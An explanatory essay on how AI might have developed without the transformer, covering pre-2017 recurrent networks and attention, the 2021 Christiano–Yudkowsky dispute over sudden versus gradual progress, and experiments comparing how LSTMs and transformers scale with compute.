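# How AI might have developed without the transformer, or with one dominant developer

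## The transformer and the what-if questions about it

The transformer is a neural network design that processes all positions of a text in parallel and relates them through attention, which computes how much weight each position gives to every other. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in June 2017 for machine translation. Almost all leading language models are now based on it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) still describes its attention mechanism as the foundation of the field, although developers increasingly combine it with other mechanisms.

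AI's reliance on a single design raises the question of how the field would have developed without it. Researchers might never have found the transformer, or might have found it only in 2020. Google might have kept it secret, or the paper might have come out on time but chatbots arrived later. Each scenario changes something different, and the size of the effect depends on exactly what it removes. Much of what people now associate with the transformer dates from 2014, three years before the transformer was published.

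### Language models before 2017

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a tiny one. To write, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. The loss is a measure of the model's error, so lower is better. A translation model works the same way, except that it also takes in a sentence in the source language.

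Before 2017 the dominant network for such work was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one token at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current token $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a running summary of the earlier tokens, to produce a new summary, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. The network contains a memory cell with three gates, each of which outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the cell's old content stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state.

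An LSTM processes the sentence "The bank flooded" one word at a time, combining each word with the result of the previous step, so it cannot start on "flooded" until it has finished with "bank". *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (2025) identifies this dependence as the bottleneck in training LSTMs on modern hardware, even though their memory use stays constant and their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

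*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used two LSTMs to translate. The first read the source sentence and condensed it into a vector (a list of numbers), and the second wrote the translation from that vector. The vector's length was fixed, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

In the same month, September 2014, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed a way around this. Its network kept one vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the network computed a weight for every source position and took the weighted average of the vectors, so different output words could draw on different parts of the source. This method is called attention. Recurrent networks trained on the same English–French data scored 17.82 without attention and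 26.75 with it on BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer, but the best network with attention showed no decline even at fifty words or more.

A year later, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, found that attention raised scores for translation between English and German by 5.0 BLEU points over systems that already used other known techniques. In all this work, attention was added to a recurrent network, which still processed the text word by word.

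### What the 2017 paper removed and kept

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model without recurrence or convolutions, the sliding filters on which the main rival designs relied. The model kept the encoder that processes the source, the decoder that writes the output, and the attention between them. It replaced recurrence with self-attention, in which the positions in a sentence give weights to each other. Others had already used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation, mostly alongside a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues claimed that their model was the first to rely on it entirely.

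Two additions made this workable. A network without recurrence has no information about word order, so the team added a position code, built from sine and cosine waves, to each word's vector. They also ran eight attention computations, called heads, side by side, because a single weighted average blurs distinct relations. Using one head instead of eight lowered the score on their development test by 0.9 BLEU.

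The arithmetic of self-attention is short enough to show on a page, using "bank" in the earlier sentence "The bank flooded". The word has at least two meanings. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute the new vector for "bank", it matches that word's query against the keys of all the words to get weights, then uses the weights to average the values. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the query for "bank" is (1, 0, 1, 2). The first number in each value stands for a financial sense and the second for a watery one.

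| Word | Key | Query × key | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |

The third column multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the products. The fourth divides by the square root of the vector length, here √4 = 2, which keeps the scores from growing too large for training. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one by raising *e* to each score (1, 2.72 and 7.39) and dividing by the total (11.11). The weighted average of the values is (0.24, 1.58). The two senses of "bank" were equally strong at the start, but the water sense is now much stronger because two thirds of the weight fell on "flooded".

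A model that writes text must not use words it has yet to write, so the designers mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity. With the mask, "bank" gets weights of 0.27 and 0.73 on the first two words, and its vector becomes (0.73, 0.73). The ambiguity remains until the network processes "flooded".

Nothing in the calculation for "bank" depends on the finished calculation for "The". One can therefore stack the three queries into a matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, and compute all three outputs together:

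$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key.

### Why this suited graphics chips

Graphics chips (GPUs) are best at large matrix multiplications. An ordinary laptop processor has four to eight versatile cores, while a GPU applies the same operation to very many numbers at once. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), Nvidia's A100 chip performs over 300 trillion operations per second when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, but at most 20 trillion in more general arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Part of the gap comes from the lower precision, but a method that consists mostly of matrix multiplication can use the chip's fastest circuits.

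Vaswani and colleagues calculated that, for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, a self-attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. With 30 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, that makes about 0.46 million operations for self-attention and 7.9 million for the recurrent layer. The number of steps that must happen one after another is constant for self-attention and equals $n$ for the recurrent layer. Feeding an LSTM many sentences at once can keep a GPU busy, but memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long. The number of operations in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have developed many variants that need less computation, which Tan and colleagues survey. The parallelism also applies mainly to training, since a transformer still writes its output one token at a time.

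There is some dispute over how much of the transformer's success came from its design and how much from the chips available. Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase of *The Hardware Lottery* to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies this idea to the transformer, arguing that its efficient training on GPUs attracted tools, benchmarks and investment, which made the design look more inevitable than it was. The argument is about incentives, and the paper does not measure how large the effect was. The effect matters for what-if questions because chip makers in a world without the transformer might have built different chips.

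The LSTM's difficulty with parallel training was also less permanent than it looked in 2017. *xLSTM* (2024) includes a variant that trains in parallel because it drops the connections from one hidden state to the next, and *ParaRNN* (2025) reports parallel training of LSTM-type networks with up to 7 billion parameters. It is hard to judge whether anyone would have developed such methods sooner without the transformer.

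### The results of 2017, and the dates around them

The larger of the two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU on the standard English-to-German test of the time, over 2 points above the best earlier result. Its English-to-French score, after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, was 41.8 according to the abstract and 41.0 according to the body of the paper. The best earlier French score listed in the paper, 41.29, came from a combination of several convolutional networks that, by the paper's estimate, took about fifty times as much computation to train. These scores are long out of date, but at the time the saving in computation was at least as striking as the gain in quality.

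Four dates matter most. Researchers introduced attention in September 2014 and the transformer in June 2017. In January 2020, researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published the scaling laws discussed below. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, five years and five months after the transformer paper.

### Three measures

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues instead calculated it from the hardware. They trained for 3.5 days on eight chips, at 9.5 trillion operations per second each, which comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

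**The scaling exponent** measures how fast a model's error falls as training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of well-tuned transformers falls in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$, where $C$ is compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Such regularities are not unique to transformers. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had already reported them for LSTM language models, though as a function of the amount of training data.

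The **compute-equivalent gain** is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of a method that halves the compute, which has a gain of 2. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, so an improvement that helps as much as multiplying training compute by five has a gain of 5.

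A single figure can mislead, however, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method's loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $C^{-\beta}$, the gain grows in proportion to $C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$. It stays constant if the exponents are equal, but with made-up values of $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\beta = 0.05$ it grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues find evidence that LSTMs and transformers have different exponents. If they are right, any figure for the transformer's advantage over LSTMs applies only at a particular scale.

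### Four what-if questions

A usable what-if question states what changes, what stays as it was, and which outcome to compare.

| Supposition | What changes | What stays fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever finds the design | No network relies on self-attention alone | Chips, data, budgets and all earlier research, including the attention of 2014 | The performance of the best remaining design at equal training compute |
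| Somebody finds it later | The date of discovery | The design itself, and the growth of computing power in the meantime | The date at which the frontier reaches a given level |
| One company finds it and keeps it | Who can read the paper and the code | The date of discovery, and rivals' skills and budgets | The gap between that company and its rivals, and how long it lasts |
| The paper appears on time but products come later | The date at which the public can use a finished system | The published research | Investment, and the frontier some years on |

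The frontier here means the best performance reached by any developer at a given date. The answer to a what-if question can depend entirely on which outcome is compared. If Google had kept the transformer to itself and continued developing it, the frontier might have been barely different while every other developer fell behind. Comparing frontiers would then show a small effect and comparing the second-best developers a large one, and both findings would be correct.

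A scenario in which nobody discovers the transformer has to specify which parts of the design are missing. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, an outline for a tutorial, builds the design in stages, starting with simple counts of word sequences. It then adds vectors for words, sliding filters, filters whose weights depend on the words under them, and finally attention over the whole text. The outline marks the step to queries, keys and values as the trickiest. This sequence is invented for teaching, and the outline attributes the real discovery to a great deal of trial and error. But it shows that the transformer combines several ideas, and a what-if scenario could remove a few of them or many.

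The effect of discovering the transformer later is hard to estimate because chips would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime. A compute overhang could have built up, meaning affordable computing power that known methods could not yet use well but a new method could exploit at once. A discovery three years late might not have left the field three years behind a decade later.

"Kept" is also ambiguous, because Google's researchers released both a paper and working code, and a company could withhold either. Rivals might also arrive at the same idea independently, as several groups were working on related designs between 2014 and 2017. If only products were delayed, every researcher could still read the paper in June 2017, so the delay would have to affect AI's development by changing the supply of money, talent and public interest of the sort that ChatGPT later drew.

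### All attention, or only self-attention

Two experiments from Google show how much the answer depends on exactly what the what-if removes. In March 2017, three months before the transformer paper, *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported tests that used over 250,000 GPU hours. The team varied one feature of a recurrent translation system at a time and held the rest constant, which is close to how a what-if should be specified. With attention, most versions scored around 22 BLEU from English to German. Without it, the score fell by about half, to 10.0 in one variant and 11.6 in another. This probably overstates what a world without attention would have lost, because researchers there would have redesigned the rest of the system to compensate, which the experiment did not allow.

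In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) in effect removed only self-attention. They built a system called RNMT+ from LSTMs, kept the attention between encoder and decoder, and applied the best training techniques then available. RNMT+ outscored the large transformer in translation from English to French (41.00 to 40.73) and from English to German (28.49 to 27.94). The transformer's French score is lower than the 41.8 reported in 2017 mainly because Chen and colleagues averaged over many checkpoints and scored the output differently. By this comparison, translation would have been no worse without self-attention.

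RNMT+ and the transformer both took five days to train for French, but RNMT+ used 32 GPUs and the transformer 16. RNMT+ also borrowed the use of several attention heads from the transformer. When Chen and colleagues removed these, its score fell to 40.44 BLEU, slightly below the transformer's 40.73. So on this task and at this scale, never finding self-attention would have meant a loss of between zero and 0.3 BLEU, and about twice the GPU time. Both experiments translated one sentence at a time with networks of at most a few hundred million parameters. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, it should be smallest in experiments of this size.

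## The 2021 dispute over whether anything would have replaced the transformer

Researchers working on translation in 2018 would have lost very little without self-attention. This doesn't settle what they would have done a few years later, when developers wanted models hundreds of times larger. In late 2021, a group of AI researchers and forecasters argued about this question in a series of published chat conversations, and readers continued the argument in the comments.

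Most of the discussion was between Paul Christiano, who researches how to make advanced AI systems safe, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of such systems. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of technology, also took part. They mainly disagreed about how much warning the world would get before AI became powerful enough to transform it. The transformer came up because a small team had produced it and a whole field had adopted it, which made it a natural test of whether such events should be surprising.

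### The case for gradual progress

Christiano thinks big jumps become rarer as a field grows. A sudden leap surprises him if many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, and he expects many people to be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He offered both as tendencies, not laws. He used "innovation" to mean an idea that took little work to find compared with all the work already spent on the problem.

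On this view, some famous jumps happened because few people were working in the field. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said computers had improved rapidly at the board game Go because people had invested so little in it before. He counted the transformer among the big wins by small groups, along with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. But he thought the transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet, and he expected later wins to keep shrinking.

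Shulman gave a statistical reason for this. He argued that in fields with thousands or millions of contributors, including computer science, progress has not depended so heavily on a few large ideas that the law of large numbers fails. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions whose sizes have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. The yearly total typically varies by about 10% if there are 100 contributions, but by only about 1% if there are 10,000, in which case no single idea matters much.

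The calculation fails if one contribution can rival all the others combined. A commenter on a later conversation in the series raised this objection, arguing that the impact of ideas is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few matter far more than the rest. The commenter also questioned whether having many researchers is what makes progress smooth. A field with many small improvements available will attract many people because the work is rewarding and doesn't require exceptional talent. The number of researchers would then be a result of currently smooth progress rather than its cause, and it wouldn't rule out a large idea that nobody has found yet.

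### The case for large insights

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that this makes its impact gradual. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not achieve 95% of the result. He said that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. He also asked where to find a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

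LSTMs with attention had most of the transformer's ideas, and one such system, RNMT+, matched it at translation. Christiano summed up the transformer's development as taking the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention. This is evidence against treating the transformer as an unexpected breakthrough, but only at the scale of the translation systems of the time.

Yudkowsky's other main claim is that more training with a given technique eventually stops helping until somebody finds a new method. He suspected that the best systems from before the transformer would have failed or levelled off if scaled up even to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, from 2018. He thought that many more ideas like the transformer remained to be found, and that human-level AI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

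Christiano partly agreed about saturation. He said that anything developed at one scale will work badly far beyond it, or at least much worse than a method that people keep adjusting as they scale it up. This may be the most useful remark in the exchange, because it distinguishes two experiments that are easy to confuse. One is to enlarge the LSTM of 2017 a thousandfold and watch it fail. The other, the only one that resembles a world without the transformer, is to give a whole field four years to enlarge the LSTM step by step and fix whatever breaks.

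The two men also disagreed about what counts as a big insight. Asked about the transformer, Yudkowsky said its place in history was hard to judge. His own example of a big insight was the discovery of how to train deep networks without their internal signals growing out of control or vanishing. Christiano saw that as an accumulation of small insights, such as better starting values and shortcuts that let signals skip layers. Counting insights won't settle much, because people can describe the same history as one large insight or several small ones.

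### How big was the jump?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could use compute as a measure. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than using four times as much compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded that threshold in the year it came out. Christiano doubted it, having earlier dismissed the step from LSTMs to transformers because its effect wasn't that big. Then he looked at the 2017 paper and read off a gain equivalent to about 100 times as much compute for English-to-German translation and about 10 times for English-to-French.

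He conceded that gains of that size surprised him and were evidence against his view. He added that there were many other data points and that he didn't expect such large wins to continue.

Yudkowsky suggested that somebody check the figures, because he thought surprising claims in papers were wrong more often than unsurprising ones. A commenter checked them and found that the same table of results supports estimates ranging from no speed-up to a speed-up of more than 300 times.

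| How to measure the gain | Estimated gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Score divided by compute, smaller transformer | about 6 to 40 times |
| Score divided by compute, larger transformer | about 1 to 6 times |
| Extra score per unit of extra compute, German | about 5 times |
| Extra score per unit of extra compute, French | about 100 to 300 times |

Much of the spread comes from which earlier model the transformer is compared with. The best earlier results came from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to train as one and usually scores only slightly higher. In the 2017 paper's German results, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ training operations. A convolutional ensemble scored 26.36 with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a single network of the same type scored 25.16 with 9.6 × 10¹⁸.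 The transformer used about 23 times less compute than the ensemble, but only about three times less than the single network.

Dividing the score by the compute doesn't work well either, because each further point takes more compute than the last. By that measure the smaller transformer is about six times "better" than the larger one, which nobody believed. The commenter's last method is meant to correct for this by comparing how much extra score each design gets from extra compute. But the transformers used the extra compute for a bigger model and the older systems used it for ensembles, so the two rates aren't comparable. This method also gives a much larger gain for French than for German, the opposite of Christiano's reading.

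Christiano probably conceded too much. The translation data don't establish a hundredfold gain, and the later comparison with RNMT+ suggests a small one. His original impression that the effect was modest looks about right for translation at that scale, though this is weak evidence about larger models.

His forecast that such wins would shrink has some later support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review of improvements in the methods behind large language models, describes the switch from LSTMs to transformers as a huge difference that grows with scale. It puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps tenfold in total, excluding a few categories it treats separately. The review draws heavily on work by Gundlach and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. One idea outweighing years of later refinements also fits Yudkowsky's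 picture of what drives progress, though it suggests that such ideas are rare.

### The claim that nothing would have followed

The strongest claim about a world without transformers came from a commenter, apparently the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was replying to Christiano's dismissal of the transformer as a modest improvement. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay sceptical that scaling transformers will lead to dangerous AI, calls Gwern perhaps the best-known promoter of the view that scaling is worrying.

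According to the comment, LSTMs almost never have more than 100 million parameters, because beyond that size they stop making good use of extra compute. Without transformers, the commenter argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, without success. Google's giant language models, their Chinese and Korean counterparts and Facebook's large audio and translation projects would never have existed. The field would have plateaued like aerospace after the 1950s, when forecasters extrapolated centuries of rising speeds and expected personal rocket cars. The commenter wrote that "nothing" would have happened without transformers, and that anyone could see this because no better recurrent network had appeared.

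For this to be right, LSTMs must stop improving, nobody must repair them, nobody must find another design, and investors must then give up.

The statement about size is too strong, since RNMT+ had over 300 million parameters and worked well. The more important question is whether large LSTMs waste compute, and the commenter cited graphs from Kaplan and colleagues that suggest they do on language. The commenter also made a rough calculation from a study of speech models, in which the transformer's error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. Extended to the compute used for GPT-3, this trend implies that an LSTM would have needed about 6.4 times as much compute as a transformer for the same result. The commenter regarded this as a lower bound, since the speech task was almost too easy to show a difference. But a model that needed six times the compute would still have been possible to build,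 so the claim that "nothing" would have replaced the transformer requires a far larger gap on language.

It is harder to say whether anyone would have repaired the LSTM, and the comment's evidence on this point is weak. No better recurrent network had appeared by 2021, but anyone who wanted better results could simply use a transformer. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard people were looking for a better recurrent network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 50% probability that LSTMs were repairable. If researchers had been trying so hard that a repairable LSTM had an 80% chance of being repaired by 2021, seeing no repair should cut the probability that LSTMs were repairable to 17%. If hardly anyone was trying and the chance of repair was only 10%, the probability falls only to 47%.

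Both sets of numbers have some support. Before 2017 researchers had spent years improving LSTMs, with every incentive to succeed, without finding one that scaled like a transformer. But they also had less computing power, and so less reason to care how very large models performed. After 2017 the incentive mostly vanished, yet those who kept trying made progress. *Language Modeling on One GPU*, a news article, describes how Stephen Merity built a recurrent language model with a single attention head that nearly matched the best results of its day after less than 24 hours of training on one GPU. If one person could do that on a home budget, a field with no alternative might have done much more. His network was small, though, so it doesn't show that the design would have kept improving at a hundred times the size. It also used attention, so it would have been available only if researchers still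 had attention without the transformer.

Another commenter pointed out a tension between the claim and the writer's earlier views. As the commenter recalled, the writer had expected most differences between designs to vanish at large scale, and had thought that recurrent and convolutional networks might have held up with minor changes to remove bottlenecks. If so, the transformer was one of several ways to remove them. *You Could Have Invented Transformers* similarly describes self-attention as mostly a way around the hidden-state bottleneck, giving the rest of the network direct access to a long input. Another method that gave such access might have had many of the same benefits.

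The last step, that spending would have stopped, assumes that developers would have concluded from one failed language model that the whole field was unpromising. They might have, since a $10 million failure would have been serious for a laboratory in 2020. But AlphaGo had won its matches before the transformer existed, so investors had other reasons to fund AI. Some of the money and talent that went into language models would presumably have gone into other methods, which may or may not have worked.

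### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have done and how successful they would have been. He then asked what the commenter was removing from history, since attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017. In the commenter's scenario, attention might have been proposed in 2014 and then forgotten, or everyone might have used it for translation without ever thinking of self-attention. Christiano said he might agree about the consequences of some versions but find those versions implausible, and therefore less interesting.

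Christiano's reply is logically correct and gives a reason to distrust the confident answer, but it doesn't show that anything would have replaced the transformer. That would take evidence about how close other researchers were to the idea, what they were working on, and whether their designs worked at scale. If no other group was near the idea and every recurrent design stalled despite serious effort, the commenter's guess would be much more plausible than Christiano allowed.

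He also had reason not to be troubled if the commenter was right about LSTMs, because his view concerns what happens when a field is already spending heavily. LSTMs that stall at 100 million parameters matter little if almost nobody is yet training anything larger. He would have been worried if methods had stalled at 10²⁵ FLOP while people were already running experiments at 10³⁰, and a new idea had then brought a more than tenfold gain.

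Language models in 2017 were far from that situation. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 14,000 times as much as the larger transformer of 2017. Developers could increase their spending so quickly only because they had started from so little. The commenter replied that the longer the field had gone without transformers, the larger the compute overhang would have become. Christiano expected any such effect to be weaker later, once developers had already made most of the spending increase they could afford.

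### Where does a field end?

Christiano's view makes predictions only if one can say how crowded a field is, and a commenter objected that this depends on where one draws the field's boundary. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were building heavier-than-air machines, so their success was a normal event for an uncrowded field. But if the field includes balloons and airships, many people were working on flight, and the brothers' success was shocking.

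The transformer's field can also be defined narrowly or broadly. In 2017, very few people were building translation systems from attention alone, far more were working on machine translation, and more still on neural networks. After any jump, a defender of gradual progress can define the field narrowly and explain the jump by saying that few people were working in it.

During the conversations, in November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames and scored about 2.7 times as high as the previous best. By one rough estimate, a leading predecessor would have needed about four times as much data to match it. Yudkowsky said that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view outright. Christiano replied that the predecessor's developers hadn't been aiming at this test, that progress on it had probably been two- to fourfold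 a year anyway, and that the task had very little economic relevance. His reply may be correct, but he gave it after seeing the result, and Yudkowsky complained that he couldn't tell beforehand which events Christiano's theory covered.

Christiano proposed betting and offered to make predictions about future results. He said it would be a significant strike against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory at translation the following year with a tenth of the compute. Cotra proposed a wager on a basket of performance measures, which Yudkowsky would win if enough of them jumped above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he too expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run. He thought sudden breakthroughs were possible but did not predict any by a given date. He could name events that would favour Christiano, such as a $10 trillion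 training budget, but admitted that these gave only Christiano ways to win. His position is therefore less likely to be proved wrong than Christiano's, but also harder to test.

The commenter who raised the boundary problem suggested, as a compromise, that a new kind of idea often starts out only slightly better than the old one but then improves faster. This fits the transformer fairly well. It would explain why LSTMs could match transformers at translation in 2018 and still have been a poor basis for GPT-3, and it agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the two designs have different scaling exponents.

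Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in large fields people notice it and invest in it before it overtakes, so forecasters can watch the gap close gradually. The transformer fits this pattern only if one counts the earlier work on attention, which had been improving for nearly three years. The transformer itself beat the best published translation systems in the paper that introduced it, so anyone tracking only transformers had no warning.

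## What training experiments show about AI without the transformer

Researchers can test part of the 2021 dispute directly by training LSTMs and transformers on the same data and comparing their losses. The few teams that have done this found that the LSTM falls further behind as the models grow, but their results imply very different rates for how fast the gap widens. Other teams have since trained newer recurrent networks with billions of parameters, and some match or beat transformers.

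### The first comparisons

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers. Both kinds of model made predictions using a context of up to 1,024 tokens of text. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. The comparison held parameters equal, not compute, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain. It does suggest that the LSTM's main weakness was its fixed-size memory, which holds a cruder record of the text as the text gets longer.

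A year later, Droppo and Elibol (2021) at Amazon compared the two designs on speech in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They used 23,000 hours of English voice commands from people's homes and trained networks to predict upcoming slices of sound instead of words. They measured excess loss, which is the loss above the floor that would remain however much compute was used. It fell as $C^{-0.167}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.197}$ for transformers, where $C$ is training compute. Halving it took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but transformers improved more with each increase in size.

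The 2021 commenter used these slopes to estimate that an LSTM would have needed 6.4 times as much compute at GPT-3's scale. The gap may be larger for text than for speech. The networks received 100 slices of sound per second, each closely resembling the one before, so a long memory probably helps less than it does with words.

### LSTMs and transformers on text

The most detailed comparison on text comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who published it in November 2025 and have since revised it. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained each model on 128-token sequences from C4, a large collection of web pages, using 40 tokens per parameter.

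The LSTM had a single layer and no attention. Most of its settings came from 2017 work by Melis and colleagues on tuning such networks. Gundlach and colleagues left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For each design, they tried eight rates at each of eleven network widths in short runs, then fitted a curve to get a rate for every size.

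Each training run produces a curve of loss against compute. For each design, the team kept only the points with the lowest loss at a given compute, from 10¹⁶ FLOP up. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that remains because language is partly unpredictable, and fitted a power law to the excess loss. It fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-0.093}$ for the transformer.

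| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Excess loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Excess loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023 | 352 times |

These figures come from the fitted lines. Individual training runs give a gap of 5.9 at the first threshold instead of 7.9.

The transformer in this comparison included refinements made after 2017, so the team also trained a "retro" version with four of them reversed. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Together, the four refinements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 3.55. The later refinements therefore explain little of the difference between the LSTM and the transformer.

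### Why the gap grows

Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute $C$ has an excess loss of $aC^{-\alpha}$, and that a transformer trained with compute $C'$ has an excess loss of $bC'^{-\beta}$. The transformer matches the LSTM when

$$bC'^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for the transformer's compute gives

$$C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's:

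$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The first factor is a constant. The second rises with compute whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, since the exponent $1-\alpha/\beta$ is then positive.

Gundlach and colleagues report $a = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for the LSTM, and $b = 86.2$ and $\beta = 0.093$ for the modern transformer. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP should then have an excess loss of 39.7 × (10¹⁸)^−0.067, or 2.47. The transformer reaches the same excess loss with (86.2 / 2.47)^(1/0.093), or about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets, about 26. The same calculation at other budgets gives the following results.

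| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 339 |

With the exponents measured on text, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. With those that Droppo and Elibol measured on speech, it multiplies the gain by only about 2. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the gain grows 48-fold with the text exponents but only 8-fold with the speech exponents, so a modest difference in exponents produces a large difference in the estimate for GPT-3.

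The result also depends on which model's compute budget is held fixed. The formula fixes the LSTM's budget and calculates how much compute a transformer would need to match it. Fixing the transformer's budget and calculating how much compute an LSTM would need gives a larger number, because the LSTM improves more slowly with additional compute. The figure of 352 appears to have been calculated with the transformer's budget fixed. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the published coefficients give a compute ratio between the LSTM and the retro transformer of about 1,400 with the transformer's budget fixed, and about 230 with the LSTM's budget fixed.

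The published 352 is lower than 1,400 mainly because it is based on developers following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on dividing compute between parameters and text. Later work found that this advice made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance saves another factor of 3.7 in compute at this scale, which brings the LSTM's total disadvantage to about 1,300. The same experiments can therefore support a figure of 230 or 1,300, so anyone quoting "352 times" should say which comparison it describes.

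### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The fitted lines begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, six orders of magnitude below 1.3 × 10²². The largest runs used roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token, so the data cover little more than one of those orders of magnitude and the other five are extrapolation. The fitted line implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach an excess loss of 2.5. That is more than any run used, so even the gap of 29 probably depends on extrapolating the LSTM's curve.

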